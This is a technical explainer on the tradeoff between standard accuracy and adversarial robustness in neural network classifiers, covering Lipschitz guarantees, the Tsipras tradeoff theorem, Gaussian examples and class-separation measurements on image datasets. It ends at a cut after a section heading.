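# Whether accuracy and robustness to input perturbations can coexist in trained networks

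## Accuracy, perturbation balls and Lipschitz constants

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as the name of an animal to a photograph. Neural networks trained on many labelled examples have high accuracy, the share of new inputs they label correctly. Many of them still give a wrong answer when someone alters the input slightly in a well-chosen direction, even when a person cannot see the change. Training methods that make networks more robust to such changes tend to lower their accuracy, and several researchers have concluded that a tradeoff between the two may be inevitable. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) dispute that conclusion in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. The disagreement is partly about mathematics and partly about what each side means when it says accuracy and robustness can coexist.

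### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described the effect in deep networks and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. They took a correctly classified image, picked a wrong label, and used an optimiser to find the smallest pixel change that made the network output that label. This worked for every image on every network they studied. One network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images, and mislabelled only 1.64% of the test digits. Changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%. The harmful directions are evidently rare, so testing with random noise misses them.

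Adversarial perturbations computed against one network can also fool another trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues split the training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Perturbations computed against a network trained on the first half, then enlarged to size 0.1, made a network trained on the second half misclassify 43% of the digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

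In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) report that a great many trained networks are still vulnerable to input perturbations. They credit Biggio and co-workers with discovering this weakness independently, in work on how an attacker might evade a classifier.

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) formally defines an adversarial example by three conditions. The altered input x′ lies within a stated distance of the original input x, both inputs have the same true label, and the classifier is right on x and wrong on x′. The condition on the true label is needed because a classifier that changes its answer has made no mistake if the alteration really turns a panda into a wombat.

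### Balls and the two accuracies

Whether a perturbation is small depends on the norm, the rule for measuring its size, so a radius means little unless its norm is stated. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any coordinate. If every pixel of an MNIST image changes by 0.1, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 and an ℓ2 size of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. If one pixel changes by 1 and the others stay the same, the size is 1 in both norms.

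The ball of radius ε around x contains every point within distance ε of x. In ℓ2 it is a round ball, and in ℓ∞ it is a cube, since each coordinate may move by up to ε independently.

Standard accuracy, also called clean accuracy, is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs for which the classifier gives the correct label at every point in the ball of radius ε around the input. The two are equal at ε = 0, and robust accuracy never increases as ε grows.

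Stability alone does not guarantee robust accuracy. A classifier that labels every input "panda" is perfectly stable, but on a test set that is half pandas, its accuracy and robust accuracy are both 50%. Yang and colleagues call a classifier robust at x if its output is constant on the ball around x, and astute at x if that output is also correct. Their "astuteness" is the same as robust accuracy.

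A ball contains infinitely many points, so nobody can measure robust accuracy by trying them all. An attack searches the ball for a misclassified point but may miss one, so the share of inputs for which it finds none is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The share of inputs for which a proof rules out misclassification anywhere in the ball is a lower bound, called certified accuracy. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) describes both bounds.

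### How large a radius the data allow

No classifier can be correct on balls of arbitrary size, because the balls around differently labelled inputs overlap once their radius is large enough. The half-separation r is half the smallest distance between two inputs with different labels. The robustness ratio ρ is ε divided by r.

If ρ is greater than 1, the balls around the two closest such inputs overlap, and no function can give both labels to the points they share. At ρ = 1, the balls touch at the midpoint between the inputs. A continuous function that equals one label throughout the first ball and the other throughout the second would have to equal both at the midpoint, so continuous functions also fail at ρ = 1, as Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) point out in *The Cost of Robustness*. If ρ is less than 1, the balls are disjoint and this obstacle disappears.

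The ratio ρ matters more than ε itself. Multiplying every input by ten also multiplies ε and r by ten but leaves ρ unchanged. Dividing the network's first-layer weights by ten then gives the original outputs with the same number of parameters.

The half-separation of a finite sample can be larger than that of the population it was drawn from, because adding inputs can reduce the smallest distance between classes but never increase it.

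### Lipschitz constants and the basic guarantee

Most classifiers compute a continuous score and then round it to a label. With two classes a single number f(x) is enough: the label is +1 where f(x) is positive and −1 where it is negative. The label jumps at the boundary, where f is zero, but the score can pass through zero gradually. The Lipschitz constant of f measures how fast the score can change. It is the smallest L for which

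|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. For a differentiable score with one output, defined on the whole input space, the ℓ2 constant is the greatest length that the gradient reaches anywhere, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, explain in their review.

The Lipschitz constant depends on the norm, sometimes heavily. Take a linear score on 784 pixels in which every pixel has weight 1/28. Its ℓ2 constant is 1, but its ℓ∞ constant is the sum of the weights, 28. A shift of 0.01 in every pixel therefore moves the score by 0.28, because the small changes all add in the same direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that this kind of linear behaviour is the main cause of adversarial examples, which had previously been attributed to nonlinearity and overfitting.

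An upper bound on L guarantees that the label stays the same within a known distance of x. If x′ is closer to x than |f(x)|/L, then by the inequality above, the scores at x and x′ differ by less than L · |f(x)|/L = |f(x)|. A change smaller than |f(x)| cannot flip the sign of the score, so x′ has the same label as x.

With a score of 0.8 and L = 4, the guaranteed radius is 0.8/4 = 0.2. At distance 0.15, the score can drop by at most 0.6, to 0.2, so the label does not change. A larger radius does not follow from these two numbers alone, because a score that falls at the full rate of 4 reaches zero at distance 0.2.

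This guarantees that the classifier gives the same label throughout the ball, so if f(x) has the wrong sign, the classifier is wrong everywhere in the ball. When the sign is right, |f(x)| is the margin, the distance between the correct class's score and the value at which the label changes.

With more than two classes, a network outputs one score per class, and the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) gives the matching result that no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than margin/(√2 · L) can change a correct prediction. The √2 appears because one score can fall while another rises, so the gap between them can change by up to √2 times the ℓ2 change in the vector of scores.

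The argument also works with a local Lipschitz constant, which bounds the change of the score only within some radius R of a given input x. If this constant is L, the label cannot change within a distance of |f(x)|/L or R from x, whichever is smaller. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) presented the first formal guarantees of this kind for individual inputs.

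### Why the constant means nothing without the margin

Multiplying f by ten raises the score from 0.8 to 8 and L from 4 to 40, so the guaranteed radius is still 0.2. Every input keeps its label because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the score's sign. Rescaling can therefore give a network any positive Lipschitz constant without changing its predictions, provided the score is not constant.

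Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, use this to answer the complaint that networks with a small Lipschitz constant are too limited to classify well. Dividing the output of any L-Lipschitz network by L gives a network with constant at most 1 and the same boundary, and hence the same standard and robust accuracy. They also replaced the labels of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, with random ones, and trained a network restricted to L ≤ 1 until it reproduced 99.96% of them. The scale of the scores matters during training, because common loss functions depend on it, but it does not affect which perturbations succeed once the network is fixed.

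L becomes informative when something pins down the scores at the data, for instance a requirement that f equal +1 or −1 there. The smallest possible example has one input of each class on a line, the negative one at −1 and the positive one at +1. The half-separation is 1. Consider two scores that both take the value −1 at the first input and +1 at the second:

- The gentle score rises in a straight line between the two inputs. Its slope is 1 and its boundary lies at 0.
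- The steep score stays at −1 until x = 0.98 and then climbs to +1 at x = 1. Its slope there is 100 and its boundary lies at 0.99.

Both scores are flat outside the range described, and both label the two inputs correctly, so standard accuracy is 100% for each. If the label must also be correct everywhere within ε = 0.5 of each input, a robustness ratio of 0.5, the gentle score passes at both inputs. The steep score fails at +1, where a step of 0.02 to the left gives the wrong label, so its robust accuracy is 50%. The guarantee at +1 is consistent with these results, with a radius of 1/1 = 1 for the gentle score and 1/100 = 0.01 for the steep one.

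At the other input, −1, the global constant guarantees the steep score a radius of only 0.01, although the boundary is 1.99 away. The score is flat from −1 to 0.98, so the local constant there is zero and the local guarantee is a radius of 1.98.

### ReLU networks

Most of the theory is about ReLU networks. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each hidden layer takes the list of numbers a from the layer before it, computes Wa + b with a matrix of weights W and a list of offsets b, and applies ReLU to every entry. The last layer computes Wa + b without applying ReLU. The whole network is therefore a continuous function made of flat pieces joined at creases.

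The width m is the number of units in the largest hidden layer. Depth is the number of layers of weights, so a network with one hidden layer has depth two. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* counts only hidden layers, so its depths are lower by one.

The parameters are all the entries of the matrices and offset lists. A layer with k inputs and j outputs has (k + 1) · j parameters, and the total p is the sum over the layers. A network for MNIST with two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs has 78,500 + 10,100 + 1,010 = 89,610 parameters. Kim and colleagues count every entry, including zeros, while others count only the nonzero entries.

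Both scores on the line are two-layer ReLU networks of width 2. The gentle one is −1 + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1), and the steep one is −1 + 100 · ReLU(x − 0.98) − 100 · ReLU(x − 1). Each has seven parameters, and the networks differ only in the values of those parameters, so neither the architecture nor the fit to the data distinguishes the robust network from the fragile one.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is intractable in general, but a crude upper bound is easy to compute. ReLU never increases distances, so the ℓ2 constant of a hidden layer is at most the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector. Multiplying the bounds for successive layers gives a bound for the whole network. Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the eight layers of the image classifier AlexNet. Ignoring the normalisation steps between layers, the product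 of these bounds is about 790,000. Even if the correct class led by 10 points, the guaranteed radius would be about 0.000009, too small to be useful in practice.

A large product of layer norms does not show that a network is fragile. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that the layers of a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large norms even when the whole network has Lipschitz constant 0. For example, a network that multiplies its input by 1,000, applies ReLU, multiplies by −1,000 and applies ReLU again outputs zero for every input. A small bound on the Lipschitz constant does rule out small adversarial perturbations at inputs with a decent margin.

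### Five questions in one

The two inputs on the line have a robust and accurate classifier with seven parameters. That does not settle whether training would arrive at the gentle score or the steep one, or how either would do on a third input. The claim that accuracy and robustness can coexist may be an answer to any of these questions:

- Existence: is there any function at all with high standard accuracy and high robust accuracy at the chosen ε?
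- Size: how many parameters, and what width, does a network need to represent such a function?
- Unseen inputs: does a network that is correct on balls around its training inputs stay correct on balls around new ones?
- Training: do the usual methods of adjusting the parameters lead to a robust network when one exists?
- Practice: what standard and robust accuracy do trained image classifiers reach today?

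## What robustness costs when classes overlap

Each input in the examples so far had one correct label. In many problems, the same input can belong to either class. For example, a hastily written digit may be a 4 on one form and a 9 on another. The half-separation of such a population is zero, so no classifier can be right throughout a ball around every input, however small the radius. Some errors are unavoidable even without perturbations. The Bayes classifier, which gives each input its more probable label, has the highest possible standard accuracy. It depends only on the data distribution, so if it is fragile, no amount of training data will yield a classifier that matches its standard accuracy and is also robust.

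### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution on which the two goals conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of d + 1 numbers, or features:

- The strong feature equals y with probability q and −y otherwise.
- Each of the d weak features is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is of order 1/√d.

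Let d = 10,000, η = 3/√d = 0.03 and q = 0.95. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features keeps the mean at 0.03y but reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√d = 0.01. Zero is then three standard deviations from the mean, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

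An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. This shifts the mean of the average to −0.03y and reduces the averaging rule's accuracy to 0.13%. The small changes add up across features, as they do in the linear score on 784 pixels.

This perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.06 × √10,000 = 6, which equals the distance between the two class means of the weak features. An attacker limited to an ℓ2 length of 1 could lower the averaging rule's accuracy only to 97.7%.

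The Bayes classifier also uses the strong feature, predicting the sign of 2.94 times the strong feature plus 0.06 times the sum of the weak ones. Its standard accuracy is 99.95%, but the same attack still lowers this to 0.6%.

### The cap on robust accuracy

The conflict extends to every classifier. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier has standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this distribution, its robust accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations of size 2η or more is at most

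δq/(1 − q).

In the proof, let A be the classifier's error rate on unperturbed inputs whose strong feature is right, and B its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. The standard error is then qA + (1 − q)B, which is at most δ by assumption.

Suppose the attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η against the label. If an input has label +1 and a right strong feature, +1, the shift gives its weak features the distribution of the −1 class. The perturbed input then has the same distribution as an unperturbed input with label −1 and a wrong strong feature. The classifier outputs +1 on such unperturbed inputs only when it makes a mistake. The same holds with the signs reversed, so the accuracy under attack is B on inputs with a right strong feature. By the same argument, it is A on inputs with a wrong strong feature. The overall accuracy under attack is qB + (1 − q)A.

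Multiplying the assumption qA + (1 − q)B ≤ δ by q/(1 − q) gives

q²A/(1 − q) + qB ≤ δq/(1 − q).

Since q is at least 1/2, q²/(1 − q) is at least 1 − q. The left side is therefore at least (1 − q)A + qB, the accuracy under attack. Robust accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy under any particular attack, which completes the proof.

With q = 0.95, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy (δ = 0.01) has robust accuracy of at most 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 19%. The limit is 76% at 96% standard accuracy and 95% at 95% standard accuracy, so each percentage point of standard accuracy above 95% lowers the limit by 19 points. A classifier that uses only the sign of the strong feature reaches 95% on both measures, because no perturbation smaller than 1 can flip that sign.

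Classifiers between the two extremes come close to the cap on robust accuracy. For example, a classifier could use either the strong feature or the average of the weak ones, chosen with equal probability for each input. Its standard accuracy would be 97.4% and its robust accuracy 47.6%, compared with a cap of 48.8%.

Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, for η ≥ 4/√d and q ≤ 0.975, minimising the soft-margin loss, a common loss for linear classifiers, gives a standard accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training minimises the loss on inputs perturbed, within the allowed radius, to make that loss as large as possible. On this distribution it gives the weak features zero weight and reaches a standard and robust accuracy of q. An attacker can subtract more from a weak feature than its mean contributes, so any weight on that feature hurts robustness. The researchers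 saw a similar pattern when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training put weight even on pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training used only pixels whose correlation exceeded a threshold that depended on ε.

### The overlap objection

Yang and colleagues reply that the example does not cover data whose classes are separated. The strong feature does not always match the label, and a Gaussian has nonzero probability in every region, so inputs from both classes occur arbitrarily close together. They add that the bound applies only when ε is at least 2η, whereas typical perturbations are much smaller than the distances they measured between images with different labels.

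The theorem needs the classes to overlap. As q approaches 1, the cap δq/(1 − q) grows without limit, and at q = 1 it disappears. The classes then lie 2 apart in the strong feature, so its sign gives 100% accuracy at every radius below 1, even though the weak features are as noisy as before. Robustness in this example never requires giving up more than 1 − q of standard accuracy, since a classifier can always use the strong feature alone.

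The point about the radius is weaker. The threshold 2η is only 0.06, while the strong feature is ±1, and the averaging rule's robust accuracy is already down to 50% at ε = η, half that threshold.

Measured separation is weaker evidence than it appears, because a finite sample from this distribution would also look well separated. In a sample of 60,000 inputs with d = 10,000, two inputs with different labels differ in each weak feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Over 10,000 features, the largest difference is almost certain to exceed 4, even for the closest of the roughly 900 million pairs. The half-separation of the sample is thus above 2, more than thirty times the ε of 0.06 that ruins the averaging rule. Some function labels the ball of radius 0.06 around every sampled input correctly, but choosing that function requires seeing the sample, and the theorem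 still caps its robust accuracy on fresh inputs.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not by themselves imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution. To conclude that, they assume that the sampled images represent the full range of each class. Tsipras and colleagues allow that an accurate and robust classifier may exist for real benchmarks, with people as the obvious candidate, but argue that standard training could still favour fragile features. Their example proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict because of the distribution itself. It gives no evidence that natural images have such a distribution, though the distances between images in a dataset cannot rule it out.

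### How far the best threshold moves

The cap is so severe because the attacker can move an input the whole distance between the class means. With smaller perturbations, the classifier with the highest robust accuracy may be close to the Bayes classifier and lose little standard accuracy.

Suppose inputs are one-dimensional and each class follows a Gaussian with variance 1. Class −1 has mean −1 and makes up 80% of inputs, while class +1 has mean +1 and makes up the other 20%. A threshold classifier predicts +1 above some value t and −1 below it. The Bayes threshold is the point where the two densities, multiplied by their class weights, are equal. This is t = log(4)/2 ≈ 0.69, which is to the right of the midpoint between the means because class −1 is more common.

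An attacker with radius ε can cause an error on any negative input above t − ε and on any positive input below t + ε. With Z a standard Gaussian variable, the robust error is

0.8 · P(Z > t − ε + 1) + 0.2 · P(Z < t + ε − 1).

This equals the standard error for two classes whose means have moved inward to −(1 − ε) and 1 − ε. At the minimum, 0.8 times the Gaussian density at t − ε + 1 equals 0.2 times the density at t + ε − 1. Taking logarithms gives 2t(1 − ε) = log 4, so for ε below 1 the best threshold is

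t = log(4)/(2(1 − ε)).

*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) proves that, for two classes that are Gaussian with the same covariance, no nonlinear classifier has a lower robust error than the best linear one.

| ε | Robust threshold | Its standard error | Its robust error | Robust error of the Bayes threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
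| 0 | 0.69 | 11.21% | 11.21% | 11.21% |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 11.25% | 12.76% | 12.81% |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 13.69% | 18.62% | 20.84% |

At ε = 0.1, the robust threshold lowers standard accuracy by 0.04 percentage points and raises robust accuracy by an equally small amount. The loss in standard accuracy is small because the standard classification error is at its minimum at the Bayes threshold, where its slope is zero. Moving the threshold by an amount proportional to ε therefore increases that error only in proportion to ε².

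At ε = 0.5, using the robust threshold instead of the Bayes threshold raises standard error by 2.5 points and lowers robust error by 2.2 points. The Bayes threshold already has higher robust error at this radius than a classifier that always answers −1, whose error is 20% at every radius. As ε approaches 1, the robust threshold goes to infinity and the best robust classifier becomes the constant classifier.

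The threshold moves only because the classes have unequal weights. With equal weights, log(4) becomes log(1) = 0, and the best threshold is 0 at every ε below 1. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) studies the corresponding problem in any dimension. It shows that one classifier minimises both standard and robust error when two Gaussian classes are balanced, but no classifier does when they are imbalanced, regardless of the training method, computing power or amount of data.

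Robust error can be high even when there is no tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. In the balanced version of the example, no classifier has lower standard or robust error than the threshold 0, which still has a standard error of 15.9% and a robust error of 30.9% at ε = 0.5. A gap between a single classifier's standard and robust accuracy is therefore not evidence of a tradeoff.

Dobriban and colleagues describe three classes, each a Gaussian, arranged in a row with weights of 35%, 30% and 35%. The Bayes classifier assigns an interval around the centre to the middle class, but a classifier that never predicts the middle class has a lower robust error than the Bayes classifier. They also show that the best robust classifier can change abruptly after a tiny change in the weights, the positions or the perturbation radius.

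### Curved boundaries in higher dimensions

In more than one dimension, the boundary between two predicted labels is a surface that can bend and have corners. *On the Tradeoff between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds how far the boundary has to move from that of the Bayes classifier to that of a classifier that minimises the robust error at radius ε among all possible classifiers.

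The Hausdorff distance measures the move. Each classifier corresponds to the set of inputs it labels +1, and the distance between two such sets is the largest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. For the thresholds 0.69 and 0.77, the sets are half-lines and the distance is 0.08. The theorem applies this measure within a bounded region of the input space.

The result rests on three assumptions:

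- Each class has a continuous density, and at every point at least one of the two densities is positive.
- Near the Bayes boundary, the densities have bounded slope, and the difference between them grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. This excludes a broad band in which the label is close to a coin toss.
- The Bayes boundary is locally Lipschitz, which permits corners but not infinitely sharp spikes.

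Under these conditions, the Hausdorff distance is at most a constant times √ε. If the boundary is also smooth, meaning its direction changes at a bounded rate, the distance is at most a constant times ε. For norms such as ℓ∞, the smoothness condition is different, and certain polygons satisfy it.

For smooth boundaries, this follows from a balance like the one in the threshold example. At each point of the new optimal boundary, the weighted density of one class at distance ε on its own side must equal that of the other class at distance ε on the opposite side. In higher dimensions, each density is also multiplied by a factor that depends on the boundary's curvature. The densities and curvature factors change by amounts proportional to ε over that distance, so the two weighted densities at the new boundary differ by order ε. By the second assumption, the new boundary therefore lies within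 order ε of the old one.

Corners move farther because cutting them off shortens the boundary. For small ε, the robust error is roughly the standard error plus ε times the length of the boundary, weighted by the density of the data, since an attacker can flip inputs within ε of it. Replacing the tip of a right-angled corner in the plane with an arc of radius s shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to s, which reduces the second term by about εs. It also mislabels an area of order s², where the densities differ by an amount of order s, which raises the standard error by about s³. The two changes balance when s is of order √ε. Morris and colleagues use this heuristic calculation to argue that the √ε rate is the best possible.

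The exponents in the new bounds do not depend on the dimension d. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε^(1/(d + 2)), which is almost useless for images, since it equals 0.997 when d = 784 and ε = 0.1. The constants in the new bounds still depend on d. For smooth boundaries, the constant grows in proportion to d if the other properties of the data stay fixed, so the guarantee for an image with thousands of pixels is informative only at very small ε.

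The theorem also has a version for classifiers that minimise the robust error on a finite sample. For smooth boundaries, it requires slightly more than ε^(−2d) training inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 inputs in two dimensions and about 10^1568 with 784 pixels, so this version is of no practical use for images.

Morris and colleagues contrast their result with the strong-and-weak-feature example, which they describe as a conflict among linear classifiers. Following Nakkiran, they suggest that flexible classifiers avoid such conflicts. That description is too narrow, because the proof of the cap holds for every classifier. The two results are compatible because the strong feature takes only two values, so it has no density and the new theorem does not apply. Even if it did, its bound would be proportional to dε = 10,000 × 0.06 = 600, which is too large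 to rule out an entirely different boundary.

### From boundary distance to error rate

A small Hausdorff distance does not imply a small error, or vice versa. If a classifier misses a tiny, remote region of class +1, the distance can be large even though almost no inputs change label. A slight shift of the boundary where inputs are dense can relabel many of them. Even if the boundary does not move at all, an attacker can still change the predicted label of any input within ε of it.

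Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) work directly with error rates in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*. A classifier's excess standard error is its standard error minus that of the Bayes classifier, and its boundary mass is the share of inputs whose predicted label a perturbation of size ε can change. They prove that the classifier's robust error exceeds the Bayes classifier's standard error by at least half the sum of these two quantities and at most the full sum.

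The upper limit follows directly because the robust error equals the standard error plus the share of inputs that are correctly classified but can be flipped. For the lower limit, the classifier is correct on at least half of the boundary mass where it agrees with the Bayes classifier. Where it disagrees, it may be correct on less than half, but the shortfall from one half is half the excess standard error at those points. The correctly classified share is therefore at least half the boundary mass minus half the excess standard error. Adding the full excess standard error to this bound gives half the sum of the boundary mass and the excess standard error.

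In the two-Gaussian example at ε = 0.5, the robust threshold has an excess standard error of 2.5 percentage points and a boundary mass of 9.4 points. The robust error should therefore exceed the Bayes error of 11.2% by 5.9 to 11.8 points, and the actual difference is 7.4. At small radii the boundary mass dominates, because it is usually of order ε while the excess standard error is of order ε². The excess standard error is of order ε² because a smooth boundary that moves by order ε crosses a region where the densities differ by order ε.

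Robustness can require giving up more accuracy when the data are less regular. Suppose the probability of label +1 crosses 1/2 many times as the input changes. For each narrow interval where the more probable label switches, a classifier can either ignore the switch and accept some standard errors, or follow it and expose the inputs near the two new boundaries to attack. If the interval has width h and the probability departs from 1/2 by about h^β, ignoring the switch adds about h^(β + 1) to the error under attack, while following it adds about ε. A robust classifier should therefore ignore switches in intervals narrower than about ε^(1/(β + 1)).

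The total increase in robust error depends on how many inputs have nearly ambiguous labels. Suppose the share of inputs whose label probability is within τ of 1/2 is at most a constant times τ^α, and let β now measure the smoothness of the label probability in its least smooth direction. Zhang and colleagues show that the unavoidable increase, in the worst case, is of order ε^(β(1 + α)/(β + 1)) when αβ is below 1 and proportional to ε when αβ is above 1. With β = 1 and α = 1/2, the exponent is 3/4, so at ε = 0.01 the increase is of order 0.03 instead of 0.01. This increase remains even if the distribution is fully known. Zhang and colleagues also identify ranges of ε in which no method can achieve the best worst-case rates for both standard and robust error.

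### Unequal variances and linear transformers

Balanced classes removed the tradeoff in one dimension, but in several dimensions differences in variance alone can cause one. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives an exact condition for when this happens. A linear transformer is a simplified version, easier to analyse, of the networks behind current language models. It receives labelled, unperturbed examples and then a new input, and must infer the task from the examples without changing its parameters. The attacker perturbs only the new input, within an ℓ2 ball with a radius smaller than the length of the mean vector.

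Every task has two equally likely Gaussian classes with opposite means and the same covariance, and tasks differ by a random rotation. Let k be the number of distinct variances among the principal directions of the covariance in which the class mean has a nonzero component. Kumano assumes that the transformer has at least k layers and that the loss is smooth, decreasing, and convex. In the limit of infinitely many training tasks and examples, the adversarially trained transformer loses standard accuracy exactly when the perturbation radius is positive and k is at least 2.

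The condition follows from the formulas for the best linear weights. The Bayes classifier weights the features by Σ⁻¹μ, where μ is the mean of class +1 and Σ is the covariance, so it divides each component of the mean by its variance. The robust optimum uses (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix and τ is a positive number that grows with the radius. This adds τ to every variance before dividing. If the variances involved are all equal, all the weights are rescaled by the same factor and the boundary stays in place; otherwise, the weights change by different factors and the boundary rotates.

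In an example with two features, each has mean 1 for class +1 and −1 for class −1, and their variances are 1 and 0.25. The Bayes weights are in the ratio 1 to 4 because the second feature is less noisy. At an ℓ2 radius of about 0.75, τ is 0.5, and adding it to each variance gives robust weights in the ratio 1/1.5 to 1/0.75, or 1 to 2. Switching from the Bayes weights to the robust weights raises error on unperturbed inputs from 1.27% to 1.69% and lowers robust error from 19.4% to 17.3%. A heavy weight on the less noisy feature reduces error on unperturbed inputs, but it also magnifies any change the attacker makes to that feature.

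Under the same condition, a positive radius and k of at least 2, standard training falls short of the best possible robust accuracy even with unlimited data. Kumano also trained six-layer transformers on two-class image tasks, using the usual nonlinear attention, which the theorem does not cover. On Caltech-256 categories absent from the training data, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6% and raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4%.

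## Separated classes and the distance-based classifier

If the robustness ratio ρ is below 1, a classifier can be both accurate and robust on the data. Yang and colleagues measured the distances between classes in four image datasets and defined a classifier that is accurate and robust whenever the classes are separated. Their construction does not show whether the classifier can be learned from examples.

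### Distances between images of different classes

Yang and colleagues measured the distance from each training image and each test image to the nearest training image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ norm on pixel values between 0 and 1. Besides MNIST, they used CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories), SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine broad classes). The values of ρ in the table use the smallest distance between two training images with different labels.

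| Dataset | Usual ε | Minimum train-train distance | Minimum test-train distance | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.29 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.66 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.06 |

All four ratios are below 1. SVHN has the least space between the balls. Its minimum distance is three times ε, and the two balls together take up 2ε of that distance.

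The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet hold only after a few images are removed. One SVHN training image appears twice, labelled once as 1 and once as 5, and a third, very noisy image is mislabelled. Yang and colleagues left out these three of the 73,257 examples. In Restricted ImageNet they left out three images that appear twice, once as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy ones. With the duplicates included, the half-separation is zero and no classifier can be perfectly accurate, though each pair forces only one error.

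Such duplicates are rare in other datasets too. Ding, Xu and Lakshmanan (2024), in *OCCAM*, counted 3 among 20,000 images from CIFAR-100, 4 among 40,000 from Tiny ImageNet and 8 among 40,000 from ImageNet-1K. These counts understate how many duplicates the full datasets contain, because a sample can miss one or both copies of a pair. A random 40,000 of Tiny ImageNet's 100,000 training images, for example, would include both copies of a given pair only 16% of the time. *OCCAM* also reports gaps between classes, but it measures distances between features computed by trained networks, which are not comparable with an attack radius in pixels.

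Yang and colleagues repeated their measurement after giving every image a random label. The minimum train-train distance fell from 0.737 to 0.231 on MNIST and from 0.212 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10. They take this as a sign that the real classes are better separated than arbitrary groups of images. But both of the lower distances exceed 2ε, so even with random labels, some classifier is correct everywhere within ε of each training image, although no classifier can predict random labels on new images. At these radii, separation comes mostly from two different images nearly always differing a lot in at least one pixel.

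### The classifier and its proof

Let X⁺ be the set of all inputs in the positive class and X⁻ the set of all inputs in the negative class, and suppose the two sets are at least 2r apart. Write dist(x, A) for the distance from x to the nearest point of a set A. The score is

f(x) = (dist(x, X⁻) − dist(x, X⁺)) / (2r),

and its sign gives x the label of the nearer class.

The score has Lipschitz constant at most 1/r. To see this, take any two points x and x′, and let a be the point of A nearest to x′. By the triangle inequality,

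dist(x, A) ≤ ‖x − a‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − a‖ = ‖x − x′‖ + dist(x′, A).

The same holds with x and x′ swapped, so the distance to a set changes by at most ‖x − x′‖. The difference of two such distances changes by at most 2‖x − x′‖, and dividing by 2r gives ‖x − x′‖/r.

The margin is at least 1 on the data. A positive input is at distance 0 from X⁺ and at least 2r from X⁻, so its score is at least 2r/(2r) = 1. By symmetry, a negative input scores at most −1.

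Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant gives a guaranteed radius of at least 1/(1/r) = r, so the label stays correct under any perturbation smaller than r. A perturbation of size ε leaves a margin of at least 1 − ε/r, or 1 − ρ. On CIFAR-10, where r is 0.106, the Lipschitz constant is at most 9.4 and the margin at the usual attack radius is still at least 0.71. Yang and colleagues state the theorem for the whole ball, including its surface, but a point halfway between the two classes has a score of 0, which doesn't determine a label.

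For the two inputs at −1 and +1 on a line, the formula gives (|x + 1| − |x − 1|)/2, which is the gentle score. If 2r is the exact distance between the classes, no other score with the same margin can have a smaller Lipschitz constant, because any such score must change by at least 2 over a distance of 2r.

With more than two classes, each class i has a score, dist(x, Xᵢ)/r, and the classifier picks the class with the lowest score. On an input from class y, the score for y is 0 and every other score is at least 2. After a perturbation smaller than r, the score for y is still below 1 and the others are still above 1, so the prediction stays the same.

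### Whether the classifier can be continuous

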